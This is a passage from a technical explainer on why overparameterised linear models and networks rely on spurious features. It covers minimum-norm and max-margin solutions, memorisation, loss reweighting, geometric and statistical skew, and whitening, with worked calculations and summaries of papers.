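| Core feature only | 0.66 | 0 | 46.7 | 16% | 16% |
| Spurious feature only | 0 | 0.89 | 19.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Both (minimum norm) | 0.42 | 0.80 | 14.6 | 82% | 0.2% |

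All three models fit the training set perfectly. The minimum-norm model is wrong on 82% of new minority examples because the memorised terms don't help with new noise lists and the larger weight on s usually overrides the core feature. Its average error, with groups weighted as in training, is about 4%, against 16% for the core-only model.

If the minority share is p, the spurious-only squared norm is 100 − 99·(1 − 2p)², while the core-only squared norm stays at 46.7, so the two are equal at p ≈ 13%. Around that point, the minimum-norm solution gradually shifts weight from the spurious feature s to the core feature as p rises. It weights them equally at p ≈ 13.5%, where its error on new minority examples is 50%. When the groups are the same size, the weight on s is zero.

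These percentages depend on how noisy the core feature is. If z were exact as well, a core-only model would have almost nothing to memorise, and the count would favour it even with 50 minority examples. However, a perfect core feature does not always prevent reliance on a spurious one.

### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues turns the comparison into a statement about the max-margin classifier itself, which may use any mixture of features. Its worst-group error is at least 2/3, with high probability, under these conditions:

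- The majority share is at least 1 − 1/2001, and there are at least 100 minority examples.
- The noise in the core feature has variance at least 1.
- The noise in the spurious feature has variance at most 1/(16·ln(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
- L is at most n_maj/360,000, which keeps memorisation expensive.
- The number of noise features N exceeds some threshold that depends on the other quantities.

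The proof has three steps:

1. The spurious-only model described above fits the training data, so the minimum-norm solution can't have a larger norm than that model.
2. A solution with so small a norm can't memorise many majority examples. At most 1 in 200 of them can get 0.9 or more of their margin from the noise features.
3. A model that memorises so few majority examples must put a large weight on s, which makes it fail on the minority.

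The last step rests on a trade-off between memorising majority examples and misclassifying new minority ones. With core noise of variance 1 and a large weight on z alone, a model has to memorise 16% of the majority examples and also gets 16% of new minority examples wrong. In both cases, 16% is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than one standard deviation below the mean. Adding weight to s lowers this cutoff for the majority and raises it by the same amount for the minority. To cut the memorised share to about half a percent, the majority cutoff has to fall to roughly 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The minority cutoff then rises to about half a standard deviation above the mean, and the model gets roughly two thirds of new minority examples wrong.

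The theorem's conditions are extreme. It needs at least 200,100 examples, with 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, while Waterbirds has 19 for every minority one. The proof also requires the dot products between noise lists to be below L/n⁶. These are typically about L/√N, so the proof needs on the order of n¹² noise features, far more than any real model has. The worked count suggests that the effect occurs under much weaker conditions, and that the constants were chosen to make the proof convenient.

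The theorem also covers a model with no noise features, which cannot memorise anything. With the same majority share, core noise of variance 1 and an exact spurious feature, its worst-group error is below 1/4 as the groups grow large, provided training gives the majority and minority equal total weight. Under that weighting, s agrees with the label as often as it disagrees, so the best coefficient on s is zero.

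*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates the role of memorisation in a simulation. Majority examples made up 90% of the data, and the spurious feature was scaled to five times its normal size. Without noise features, a linear model first learned the spurious feature and then shifted to the core feature, because it had no other way to fit the minority examples. When noise features were added, the model memorised those examples and never shifted to the core feature.

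They also state a theorem in which a majority share of just 50.1% makes a model follow the spurious feature if that feature is scaled up enough. Scale alone would not have this effect in the worked count. A larger s needs a smaller weight, but that reduces only the c² term, which is 0.8 out of 19.8, and memorising the minority examples adds as much to the total as before. Scale matters far more when L is large compared with n, because memorisation then adds so little to the norm that an ordinary-sized core feature hardly reduces it.

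### Why reweighting the loss leaves the solution unchanged

A standard remedy for small groups is to weight each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. This weighting doesn't make up for the small number of minority examples in a minimum-norm interpolating model. The minimum norm depends only on the constraints the solution must satisfy, and the model must fit every example whatever its weight.

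For squared error, the earlier argument about gradient descent also applies when the training examples have different loss weights. A loss weight changes how far each step moves along a training input, but every step is still a combination of training inputs, so training from zero still ends at the minimum-norm solution. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, even for methods that change the loss weights during training, such as those that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. When they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ordinary training and two kinds of reweighting all produced the same model weights.

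In classification, the explanation lies in the shape of the logistic loss. For large margins it is close to e^(−margin), and multiplying it by q gives

q·e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln q)).

A loss weight of 62 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 62, or about 4.1, from the example's margin. Margins grow without limit during training, so a fixed shift eventually makes no difference to the direction of the model's weights. The weighted and unweighted models converge to the same max-margin classifier, so Theorem 1 applies to both.

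Convergence to the max-margin classifier is slow, so loss weights can still matter for much of training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first observed that loss weights affected deep networks early in training, and that the effect faded over successive passes through the data as long as the networks could separate the training examples. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) supports this with a proof that the weights don't affect the final margin as the penalty on the model's norm goes to zero, although they can change how quickly training gets there.

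Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without reweighting ends at the same outputs. The rare groups here are classes rather than combinations of label and spurious feature, but early and late training differ in the same way.

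A small penalty on the network's weights doesn't make reweighting work either. Zhai and colleagues prove, for very wide networks trained with squared error, that if the penalised model's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from the ordinary model's by at most order √ε. The loss weights therefore matter much only when the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. They have no such theorem for networks trained for classification without a penalty, because the network's weights keep growing and the linear approximation used in the proof no longer holds.

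The failure is specific to certain losses and to models that can interpolate. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier results all concern losses with an exponential tail, like the logistic loss. With these losses, no choice of weights helps. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, studied a similar Gaussian model with at least on the order of n² features. They derived a lower bound on worst-group error that holds for any group weights and rises with the ratio of majority to minority examples and with the strength of the spurious feature. If the core and spurious features are equally strong and the imbalance grows fast enough with the number of features, the error never falls below a fixed constant.

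Reweighting does work when a model has fewer features than examples and can't separate the classes, but the best weights depend on the model's size. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) calculates the best weight for a rare class under squared error. If 20% of examples belong to that class, the usual rule gives them a weight of 4, the ratio of the class sizes, which is right when examples vastly outnumber features. With one feature for every five examples, the best weight is 7. With more than two features for every five examples, no finite weight makes the two classes' error rates equal. Reweighting therefore gradually becomes less effective as a model approaches the size at which it can interpolate.

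### The experiments of 2020

Sagawa and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data and on the two image datasets. They used the reweighted loss throughout and varied only model size.

The synthetic data had 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example had 100 core features with noise of variance 100 and 100 spurious features with noise of variance 1. Averaging the features of each kind reduces the noise variance to 1 for the core features and 0.01 for the spurious ones. The model was logistic regression on random features, which are fixed random combinations of the inputs with negative values set to zero. Adding more random features makes the model larger. For Waterbirds, the researchers applied the same method to the outputs of a fixed, pretrained image network. For CelebA, they trained networks of different widths from scratch.

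| Data | Model | Lowest worst-group error, by a model too small to interpolate | Worst-group error of interpolating models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Logistic regression on random features | 28.5% | about 55% |
| CelebA | ResNet10, width 1 to 96 | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | Logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random features | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best |

The small models had a worst-group training error of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models made no training errors but did much worse on new examples from the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Average test error fell as model size increased.

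The synthetic results agree well with the memorisation account. For a 10% minority with L = 1, the idealised count predicts a minority error of about 58%, close to the roughly 55% that the large models reached. When the researchers removed the signal from the spurious features and left only their noise, large models no longer did worse than small ones, and an interpolating model had the lowest worst-group error.

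They then varied two quantities expected to affect worst-group error: the majority group's share of the data, and the noise in the spurious features relative to the core features. When the majority and minority groups were the same size, large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones, but they did progressively worse by comparison as the majority share increased. Small models beat large ones only when the spurious features were no noisier than the core features, and the gap widened as the noise in the spurious features fell further. Reducing that noise made little difference to the small models. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reports that, in linear regression, accuracy on the minority group gets worse with model size if the signal is strong relative to the noise.

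Small models did well on the minority groups only when reweighting increased the penalty for errors on those groups, since they had no spare capacity to memorise the minority examples. With the ordinary loss, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, whatever the size of the model. For large models on Waterbirds, reweighting made almost no difference (42.4% at best, against about 44%), as the theory predicts. Unlike reweighting, discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size changes the constraints, and it worked much better on large models.

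The image experiments are weaker evidence for the mechanism than the synthetic ones. Widening a network trained from scratch changes which features it learns as well as how much it can memorise, so the CelebA result has more than one possible explanation. The Waterbirds experiment avoids part of this problem by keeping the image network fixed, but neither experiment measured memorisation directly.

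Bayat and colleagues later came closer to doing so by estimating how much a network's confidence in the correct label of a Waterbirds training image depended on having that image in the training set. The dependence was stronger for the minority groups than for the majority groups, as we would expect if the network had memorised the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues note that their explanation depends on the spurious feature being less noisy than the core feature, which may not be true of real data. An accurate rule based on core features might instead require larger weights because it is more complex. A minimum-norm model could then avoid that rule even if it left few examples to memorise.

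## Why a perfectly predictive core feature is not enough

In many image tasks, the core feature perfectly predicts the label, and trained networks still use a spurious one. For example, a bird's body determines its species whatever is behind it, but networks still use the background. The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues doesn't cover these cases because it assumes a noisy core feature. If the core feature sometimes points to the wrong label, the spurious feature carries information that the model can't get elsewhere, so even the best possible classifier for the training distribution would use it. Reliance on the spurious feature would then have little to do with small weights.

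In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the simplest tasks on which linear classifiers still fail. They found that a perfect core feature protects a max-margin classifier from relying on spurious features only if fitting the whole training set requires a weight norm barely larger than fitting the minority examples alone.

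### Tasks that should be easy

They call a task easy to learn if it meets five constraints, each of which removes a known reason for failure:

1. The core features determine the label exactly.
2. The core features have the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose the true boundary is at −0.5 but training shows only core values of ±2 and ±3. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, and the classifier gets a positive example at −0.4 wrong without any spurious feature being involved.
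3. Once the label is known, the core features carry no information about the spurious one. This excludes the redundant feature of Khani and Liang, which is a function of the core features.
4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes two values in training, B and −B. With many weak spurious features, a vote among them could label every training example correctly, and there would be no minority left to fit.
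5. The model receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs. If one input were the sum of a core value of ±1 and a spurious value of ±0.5, it would have the right sign on every example, and a max-margin classifier would use it.

The simplest such task has one core feature, equal to the label, and one spurious feature s, equal to B or −B. With weight b on the core feature and c on s, the margin is b + cB on majority examples and b − cB on minority examples. Both margins must be at least 1, and adding these two conditions gives b ≥ 1. The minimum-norm solution is therefore b = 1 and c = 0.

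The max-margin classifier therefore ignores s, however strongly s correlates with the label, as long as the training set has at least one minority example. One such example imposes the same constraint as a thousand. This setup resembles a small version of the Waterbirds problem, with the same four groups, but it does not reproduce the failure seen there.

### Geometric skew

The four points lack variety within each group. Suppose some animals are harder to make out than others, so the core feature is y for an easy image and y/4 for a hard one. The core feature's sign still always gives the label. The training set has thousands of majority examples, both easy and hard, but only five minority examples, all easy. Let B = 1.

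A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 4 to give the hard images a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 16. The max-margin classifier has weights of 1.6 on the core feature and 0.6 on s, with a squared norm of 2.92. Its margin is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 on the hard majority images and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 on the easy minority images. On a new minority image that is hard, the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier mislabels it. This happens because the few minority images in the training set happened to be easy to fit. The classifier can't be memorising individual images, since it has only two weights.

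Nagarajan and colleagues generalise this. Let M be the norm of the smallest core weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let m be the smallest norm that does so for the minority examples alone. Since fewer examples mean fewer constraints, m can't exceed M. They call a large gap between M and m a *geometric skew*. Let γ = cB be the amount that s adds to the margin of each majority example and subtracts from the margin of each minority example. Their theorem gives upper and lower bounds on γ.

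The lower bound comes from comparing two norms:

1. Give s a weight of 1/B, which adds 1 to every majority margin and subtracts 1 from every minority margin. Then double the core weights that fit the minority, which adds at least 2 to every minority margin. If those core weights leave the majority on the correct side, every margin is at least 1. The squared norm is 4m² + 1/B², and the max-margin classifier can't have a larger one.
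2. If s contributes γ, between 0 and 1, the core features still have to supply at least 1 − γ on every example. That takes a norm of at least (1 − γ)M.

Putting the two together gives

γ ≥ 1 − 2·√((m/M)² + 1/(4B²M²)).

The theorem's statement uses m/M where its proof has (m/M)², so the stated bound is weaker. The further condition that m is less than about half the norm needed to fit the majority ensures that γ is positive.

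The upper bound is shorter. On minority examples the core features have to supply 1 + γ, which takes a norm of at least (1 + γ)m. The total can't exceed M, because using the core features alone is always an option. So

γ ≤ M/m − 1.

When M is large, the lower bound approaches 1 as the minority shrinks and m/M approaches zero. Reversing the sign of s then reduces a margin of about 1 by about 2, so the classifier gets the example wrong. When m and M are nearly equal, the upper bound pushes γ towards zero, as in the four-point example. In the example with hard and easy images, m = 1 and M = 4, so the bounds put γ between 0.44 and 3. Its actual value is 0.6. Nagarajan and colleagues did not aim for tight bounds.

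A classifier can have a positive γ and still classify minority images correctly. If the hard images had a core value of y/2 instead of y/4, the weights would be 4/3 and 1/3, and a new hard minority image would get 2/3 − 1/3, which is still correct. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of the theorem in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* and give another example of a classifier with positive weight on s and perfect test accuracy.

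### The test on handwritten digits

To test whether real data have a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the MNIST dataset. The core features were 50,000 random features of each image. The spurious feature was 100 or −100, so its magnitude was about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector. In the test data, the spurious feature always disagreed with the label.

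As the share of training examples on which s agreed with the label rose from 50% to 100%, test accuracy fell steadily. The norm needed to fit the digits also grew with the number of examples, up to the largest set of 6,400. Both results held for a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

Mathematically, the norm cannot fall as examples are added. The experiment found that it rises a lot, which the theorem assumes. The researchers suspect that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder images, as in the example above. But a model with 50,000 random features can fit almost any labels on 6,400 images, so part of the growth may come from memorising individual images through their incidental details. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and it is a less clean test of a "perfect" core feature than the theory suggests.

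A geometric skew can arise even when the obvious spurious feature is unrelated to the label. The same researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs at random, making nearly all of them bluish and only about 20 of 18,000 greenish. When every test photograph was greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20% or more. They attribute the drop to detectors that use the difference between the blue and green channels. This difference is a copy of the picture in a bluish photograph and its negative in a greenish one, so a detector that uses it works on the majority and gives the opposite answer on the rest. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training photographs were greenish.

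### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also leave weight on s when there is no geometric skew, because training stops after a finite time. Nagarajan and colleagues call this *statistical skew*. For the four points with B = 1, an exponential loss and very small steps, they solve the training path exactly. If p is the majority share and t the training time, the weights satisfy

b + c = ln(1 + 2pt) and b − c = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

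With p = 0.9, the ratio c/b is 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000, although its limit is zero. The first steps increase c in proportion to 2p − 1, the excess of majority over minority examples. By the time the minority examples dominate the loss, the gradients are tiny, so the ratio shrinks very slowly. The classifier always gets these four points right because b stays above c, but it would fail if s took much larger values in use.

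One experiment to isolate this effect in networks used a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. The half in which they agreed was then copied until it outnumbered the other half by ten to one. Copies add no new constraints, so they cannot change a max-margin solution. Yet networks trained with the copies relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained without them, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

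*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that, early in training, the part of a network that handles the spurious feature learns faster than the part that handles the core feature if the spurious feature is stronger, even after its strength is discounted for its imperfect correlation with the label. Neither result concerns the minimum norm, but both matter here because it is easy to mistake an unfinished training run for a max-margin solution.

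### A scaled-up spurious feature against a perfect core feature

Puli and colleagues give conditions under which the max-margin classifier itself does worse than chance on the minority. Their input has d features: a core feature equal to the label, a spurious feature equal to B or −B, and d − 2 noise features, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Such data meet all five constraints. The training set has n examples, k of them in the minority.

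Their Theorem 1 says that s contributes more to the margin than the core feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if n is large enough and

- k is less than n/10,
- d is at least C₁·k·ln(3n), and
- B is greater than C₂·√(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. On a new minority example the two features then add up to a negative number, and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt. Accuracy on the minority is therefore at most 50%.

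The proof compares the cheapest classifier of each kind. One that ignores the core feature can put a weight of 1/B on s. That gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority −1, so each minority example needs a boost of 2 from its own noise. An example's noise list has a squared length of about d, so each boost adds 4/d to the squared norm. The total is about

4k/d + 1/B².

For any classifier in which the core feature contributes at least as much as s, we can average the margins over the k minority examples and 9k majority examples. The spurious feature raises the margin on nine tenths of these examples and lowers it on one tenth, so with a core weight of b, the two features together contribute at most 1.8b on average. Noise must supply the rest of the margin, but averaging over ten times as many examples as the minority contains largely cancels their noise lists, so the noise weights must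 be large. When d is much larger than k, the squared norm is at least about 10k/d, which exceeds 4k/d + 1/B² once B is large enough.

Sagawa and colleagues' argument requires memorising examples to add a lot to the model's norm, so that relying on a noisy core feature would make the norm too large. When the core feature is perfectly predictive, memorisation must instead add little to the norm, at least for the minority. If memorising all k exceptions adds less than a weight of 1 on the core feature would, minimising the norm favours memorisation over using the core feature.

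The theorem does not require d to exceed n, and a corollary states the result for d below n. However, the constants in the proof make C₁ more than five million, so the guarantee covers this case only for datasets of over 100 million examples, even if just one is a minority example. A rough calculation shows that the mechanism itself does not need a dataset this large.

### An idealised calculation

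Suppose the noise lists are perfectly perpendicular, each with squared length d, and the model memorises only minority examples. Let γ be the spurious feature's share of the majority margin, so the core feature supplies 1 − γ. The minority margin before memorisation is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, and each minority example needs a boost of 2γ. The squared norm is

(1 − γ)² + γ²/B² + 4kγ²/d,

which is smallest at

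γ = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d).

For d = 2000, k = 100 and B = 10, the spurious feature supplies 1/1.21, or about 0.83, of the margin, and the core feature supplies only 0.17. The classifier's squared norm is also about 0.17, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the core feature alone. On new minority examples the two features sum to −0.65, and random noise adds a term of typical size 0.37, so the classifier gets about 96% of them wrong.

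The formula also covers the earlier cases. Without noise features, memorisation is impossible, 4k/d is effectively infinite, and γ is zero, as with the four points. For large B, the spurious feature overtakes the core feature when k drops below about d/4.

The idealisation ignores the fact that random noise lists are not quite perpendicular. Memorising 100 minority examples therefore also shifts each majority margin at random, by about 0.37 here, and the model has to raise any that fall below 1. The idealisation also ignores that the model may memorise part of the majority to keep its other weights smaller. Finally, the formula omits the size of the majority, though a larger majority means more margins to raise.

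For large Gaussian samples, Gordon's comparison inequality, a standard tool for random matrices, removes these assumptions. Let r be the norm of the noise weights and u the margin that the core and spurious features supply, which is b + γ for the majority and b − γ for the minority. With d now counting only the noise features, suitable noise weights exist when

n·E[max(0, 1 − u + r·g)²] ≤ d·r²,

where g is a standard normal number and the average runs over both groups. Minimising b² + γ²/B² + r² under this condition, with B = 10, gives the following approximate values:

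| Training examples | Minority examples | Noise features | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Error on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 298 | 0.99 | 0.09 | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 798 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 96% |

With 2,000 noise features, the idealised answer was roughly right. The last row also supports the corollary at an ordinary scale. The model has fewer than half as many weights as training examples, but it still misclassifies nearly all new minority examples.

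### The run with 1,000 examples

Puli and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a linear model trained on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10. The spurious feature agreed with the label on 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on the test set, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority group and 30% on the minority group.

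They attribute this to the preference for a large margin and propose losses that favour equal margins instead. The first row of the table suggests a different reading, because the max-margin classifier in this same setting relies almost entirely on the core feature. Even the idealised formula gives γ = 0.43, which leaves the core feature ahead. With only three noise features per minority example, memorising the exceptions requires a far larger norm than using the core feature.

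So the trained model was probably still far from the max-margin direction. Its training loss of about 10⁻⁹ rules out a poor local minimum, as the researchers point out, but Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss can become tiny long before the direction converges. The run is therefore good evidence that training can produce a model that relies on a spurious feature, despite a perfect core feature and fewer weights than examples, but poor evidence that the minimum norm is the reason.

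Another of their runs fits the theory better. With d = 800 and a very small penalty on the weights, which should lead towards the max-margin solution, test accuracy was about 50%, close to the 51% implied by the second row of the table. The agreement may be partly luck, since the optimiser they used, AdamW, does not apply exactly the penalty that the theory assumes. Larger penalties made accuracy worse because they favour small weights, and a feature ten times the size of the core feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output.

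### Whether overparameterisation is the cause

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse on the minority, which suggests that overparameterisation causes the failure. Whether it does depends on what the term means. If it means having more weights than training examples, the last row of the table is a counterexample. If it means having more weights than an exact fit requires, Puli's model is overparameterised at any size, because one weight on the core feature is enough to fit every training example.

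In the table, the minority error rises gradually with the number of noise features, from almost zero at 298 to 91% at 2,000. It already exceeds 50% at 798, where the model still has fewer weights than the 1,000 examples. Each added feature brings its own variance, so the model can memorise an exception with a smaller weight norm. When the model cannot memorise any examples, extra training removes the problem, as in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues. Trained networks show signs of a similar split between minority and majority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons strongly affects training performance on minority examples and barely affects it on the majority.

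A model can also fail this way without the capacity to memorise its training examples. The classifier for hard and easy images had only two weights, and it failed because it had too few minority examples to include a hard one. More parameters make a geometric skew more likely, but a small minority can produce one even in a model with few parameters.

In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) attribute the reliance on spurious features to interpolation itself. They study linear classification with data from two sources, between which the strength of the spurious correlation differs. For any positive margin up to a limit that depends on the sample size, they construct high-dimensional data on which achieving that margin leads to failure. Every learning rule that achieves it on the training set has an error of at least 50% when the spurious correlation shifts to its worst value.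 A rule that accepts some training errors can make this worst-case error as small as desired.

A classifier based only on the core feature would separate the same training data, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that separate the data, whatever norm the algorithm minimises. However, Puli and colleagues note that the spurious feature in this construction still carries information about the label once the core feature is known. The theorem therefore doesn't show that interpolation must fail when the core feature is perfect, and interpolation doesn't fail on the four points.

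## How feature scale and variance decide which feature is used

The squared norm of the weights depends on the units of the features. Suppose there is a single training example with input (1, 3) and label 1. The minimum-norm fit is (0.1, 0.3), so the first feature supplies 10% of the output and the second supplies 90%. Dividing the second feature by three doesn't change the information in the data, but the input becomes (1, 1) and the fit becomes (0.5, 0.5), so each feature supplies half of the output.

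With one example, a feature's share of the output is proportional to the square of its size. This is why scaling up the spurious feature by the factor B in the previous section let the model use it with so little weight norm. Scale matters only when many different sets of weights satisfy the constraints. In least squares with more examples than features, the data determine the weights, so dividing a feature by three triples its weight and leaves every prediction the same.

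### The cost of using a direction

Real features are correlated, so the scale of each one taken separately isn't enough to work out the cost of using it. Any centred dataset has perpendicular *principal directions* along which the data are uncorrelated. Let λₖ, with a subscript, be the variance of the data along direction k (λ alone is still the ridge penalty), and let wₖ be the model's weight on that direction. The direction typically changes the output by vₖ = wₖ√λₖ, so the squared norm is

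‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) uses this formula to explain why max-margin classifiers favour high-variance directions. A direction with variance 25 needs a fifth of the weight of a direction with variance 1 to have the same effect on the output, so it adds 1/25 as much to the squared norm. A ridge penalty creates the same preference because it is the same sum multiplied by λ.

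To measure how far a classifier follows this preference, they use the Rayleigh quotient,

Σ λₖwₖ² / Σ wₖ²,

which is the average variance of the directions the classifier uses, weighted by its squared weights. They call a classifier with a higher quotient "simpler". The word has a narrow meaning here, because a high-variance direction need not be simple in any other sense.

The preference makes a model rely on a spurious feature only if that feature has high variance. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) give some evidence in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that spurious features in images have high variance. They split the output of small convolutional networks into components, ordered by a quantity that corresponds to variance in a linear model, and mapped which pixels affected each component. On Waterbirds, the top components responded to the background. On CelebA, the top components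 responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair.

### Standardising is not enough

A common precaution is to standardise the data by centring each feature and dividing it by its standard deviation. This fixes the (1, 3) example, but it doesn't help if the spurious feature appears as nine identical copies, each the same size as the core feature. The input is then ten ones, and the minimum-norm fit gives each a weight of 0.1. The nine copies together supply 90% of the output, the same share as a single spurious feature of size 3.

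Standardising leaves the copies unchanged because each already has unit variance. Whitening also removes correlations, so it merges the copies into one direction with the same variance as every other. A network's internal features probably include many partial copies of something as prominent as a background.

Standardising also depends on how the data are divided into features, and it can favour solutions that use a rare feature. If a word occurs in 1% of comments, the standard deviation of its indicator is about 0.1, so standardising makes the indicator about ten times larger. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) notes that there is no obvious way to scale binary features, although the choice changes the weights in penalised regression.

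### What whitening does to a max-margin classifier

On whitened data every λₖ is 1, so the squared norm is just Σ vₖ². For centred data this sum is also proportional to the sum of the squared margins, because an example's squared margin is its squared output when the label is +1 or −1. The max-margin problem on whitened data is therefore

minimise the sum of squared margins, subject to every margin being at least 1.

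After whitening, margins above 1 increase the objective, whereas on the original data they do not by themselves. Whitening therefore favours equal margins, which Puli and colleagues had proposed as a way to avoid spurious features.

Whitening can remove the reliance on spurious features completely when there are fewer features than examples (d < n). In the task of Puli and colleagues, the core feature equals the label exactly, so using it alone gives every example a margin of 1, which is the lowest possible total. Puli and colleagues also proved that no other weights give equal margins when d < n and the noise is random. Holstege and colleagues combine these two facts to show that, with probability one, the whitened classifier uses only the core feature.

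With more features than examples, whitening makes the training examples perpendicular and equally long, apart from a small correction for centring. Fitting one example then doesn't help fit another, so the smallest weights give every example a margin of exactly 1. Holstege and colleagues prove that, for balanced labels, these weights translate back to X⁺y in the original features, which is the minimum-norm regression on the labels. In the original units, whitening therefore replaces one minimum-norm solution with another. It has no effect when the two solutions are the same, as they are with a great many independent features of equal variance.

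How much this helps depends on the data. For d noise features of variance 1, with d above n, fitting the leftover errors rᵢ through noise adds about Σrᵢ²/(d − n) to the squared norm. If the core feature contributes b to the margin and the spurious feature contributes γ, the whitened classifier minimises approximately

b² + γ²/B² + Σrᵢ²/(d − n).

The table applies this to the data from the previous section, with B = 10 and 100 minority examples.

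| Training examples | Noise features | Core and spurious contributions, original data | Core and spurious contributions, whitened | Minority error, original data | Minority error, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 798 | 0.56 and 0.62 | 1 and 0 | 55% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 and 1.12 | 1 and 0 | 96% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.22 and 0.76 | 0.27 and 0.58 | 91% | about 76% |

Whitening solves the problem when d is below n, but it helps only a little in the last row.

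### The theorem for large samples

Holstege and colleagues prove a more favourable result for d above n by keeping the *total* variance of the noise features fixed as n and d grow in proportion. Each noise feature then becomes smaller, and memorising examples dominates the norm, so the scale of the other features stops mattering. Let σ² be the noise variance in both the core feature and the unscaled spurious feature, and let ρ be the majority share minus the minority share. The contributions tend to

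core: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

The factor B does not appear. For σ = 0.1 and a 90% majority, the contributions are 0.97 and 0.02.

They tested the same setting in 100 simulations with 1,000 examples, B = 5 and a total noise variance of 400. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label half the time. Without whitening, accuracy fell as they added noise features. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it stayed well above the unwhitened result when there were more. A sample of 1,000 is still some way from the theorem's limit. For 2,000 noise features, the formula, adjusted for their variance, gives contributions of 0.64 and 0.28 under plain whitening.

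The limits in the theorem are the weights that least squares would give to the two features with unlimited training data. Whitening can therefore remove the advantage of scale, but not the advantage of a spurious feature that predicts the label better than the core feature. The theorem assumes that both features are equally noisy. In the worked count based on Sagawa and colleagues' model, only the core feature is noisy, and the same calculation gives contributions of about 0.16 from the core feature and 0.76 from the spurious one.

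The max-margin classifier in that example had contributions of 0.42 and 0.80 and misclassified 82% of new minority examples. Whitening would raise this error rate to nearly 100%, because the whitened problem penalises margins far above 1. A noisy core feature gives some examples such margins, so the whitened problem reduces the weight on that feature.

### When d is close to n

Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation in the training set. When d is close to n, some directions have almost no variance in the training set but ordinary variance in new data. Whitening scales these directions up enormously, so the classifier can use them to fit the training labels.

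The theorem also gives the size of the noise weights, from which we can work out the damage. For σ = 0.1 and a 90% majority, noise adds a random term to the output on each new example with variance

0.0097 / (d/n − 1).

With twice as many features as examples, the term has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is harmless. With 1% more features than examples, the standard deviation is 0.99, about as large as the contribution of the core feature, and the classifier misclassifies roughly one in six new examples. Holstege and colleagues found the same dip in accuracy in their simulations. When d is well below n, the noise features can't fit the labels, and when d is well above n, the fit spreads over many of them with small weights.

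To avoid the dip, they normally whiten with a shrinkage estimator, which keeps the principal directions but corrects the estimated variance of each. The estimator mattered less on real data. Its average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was slightly higher than that of plain whitening, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Benchmarks

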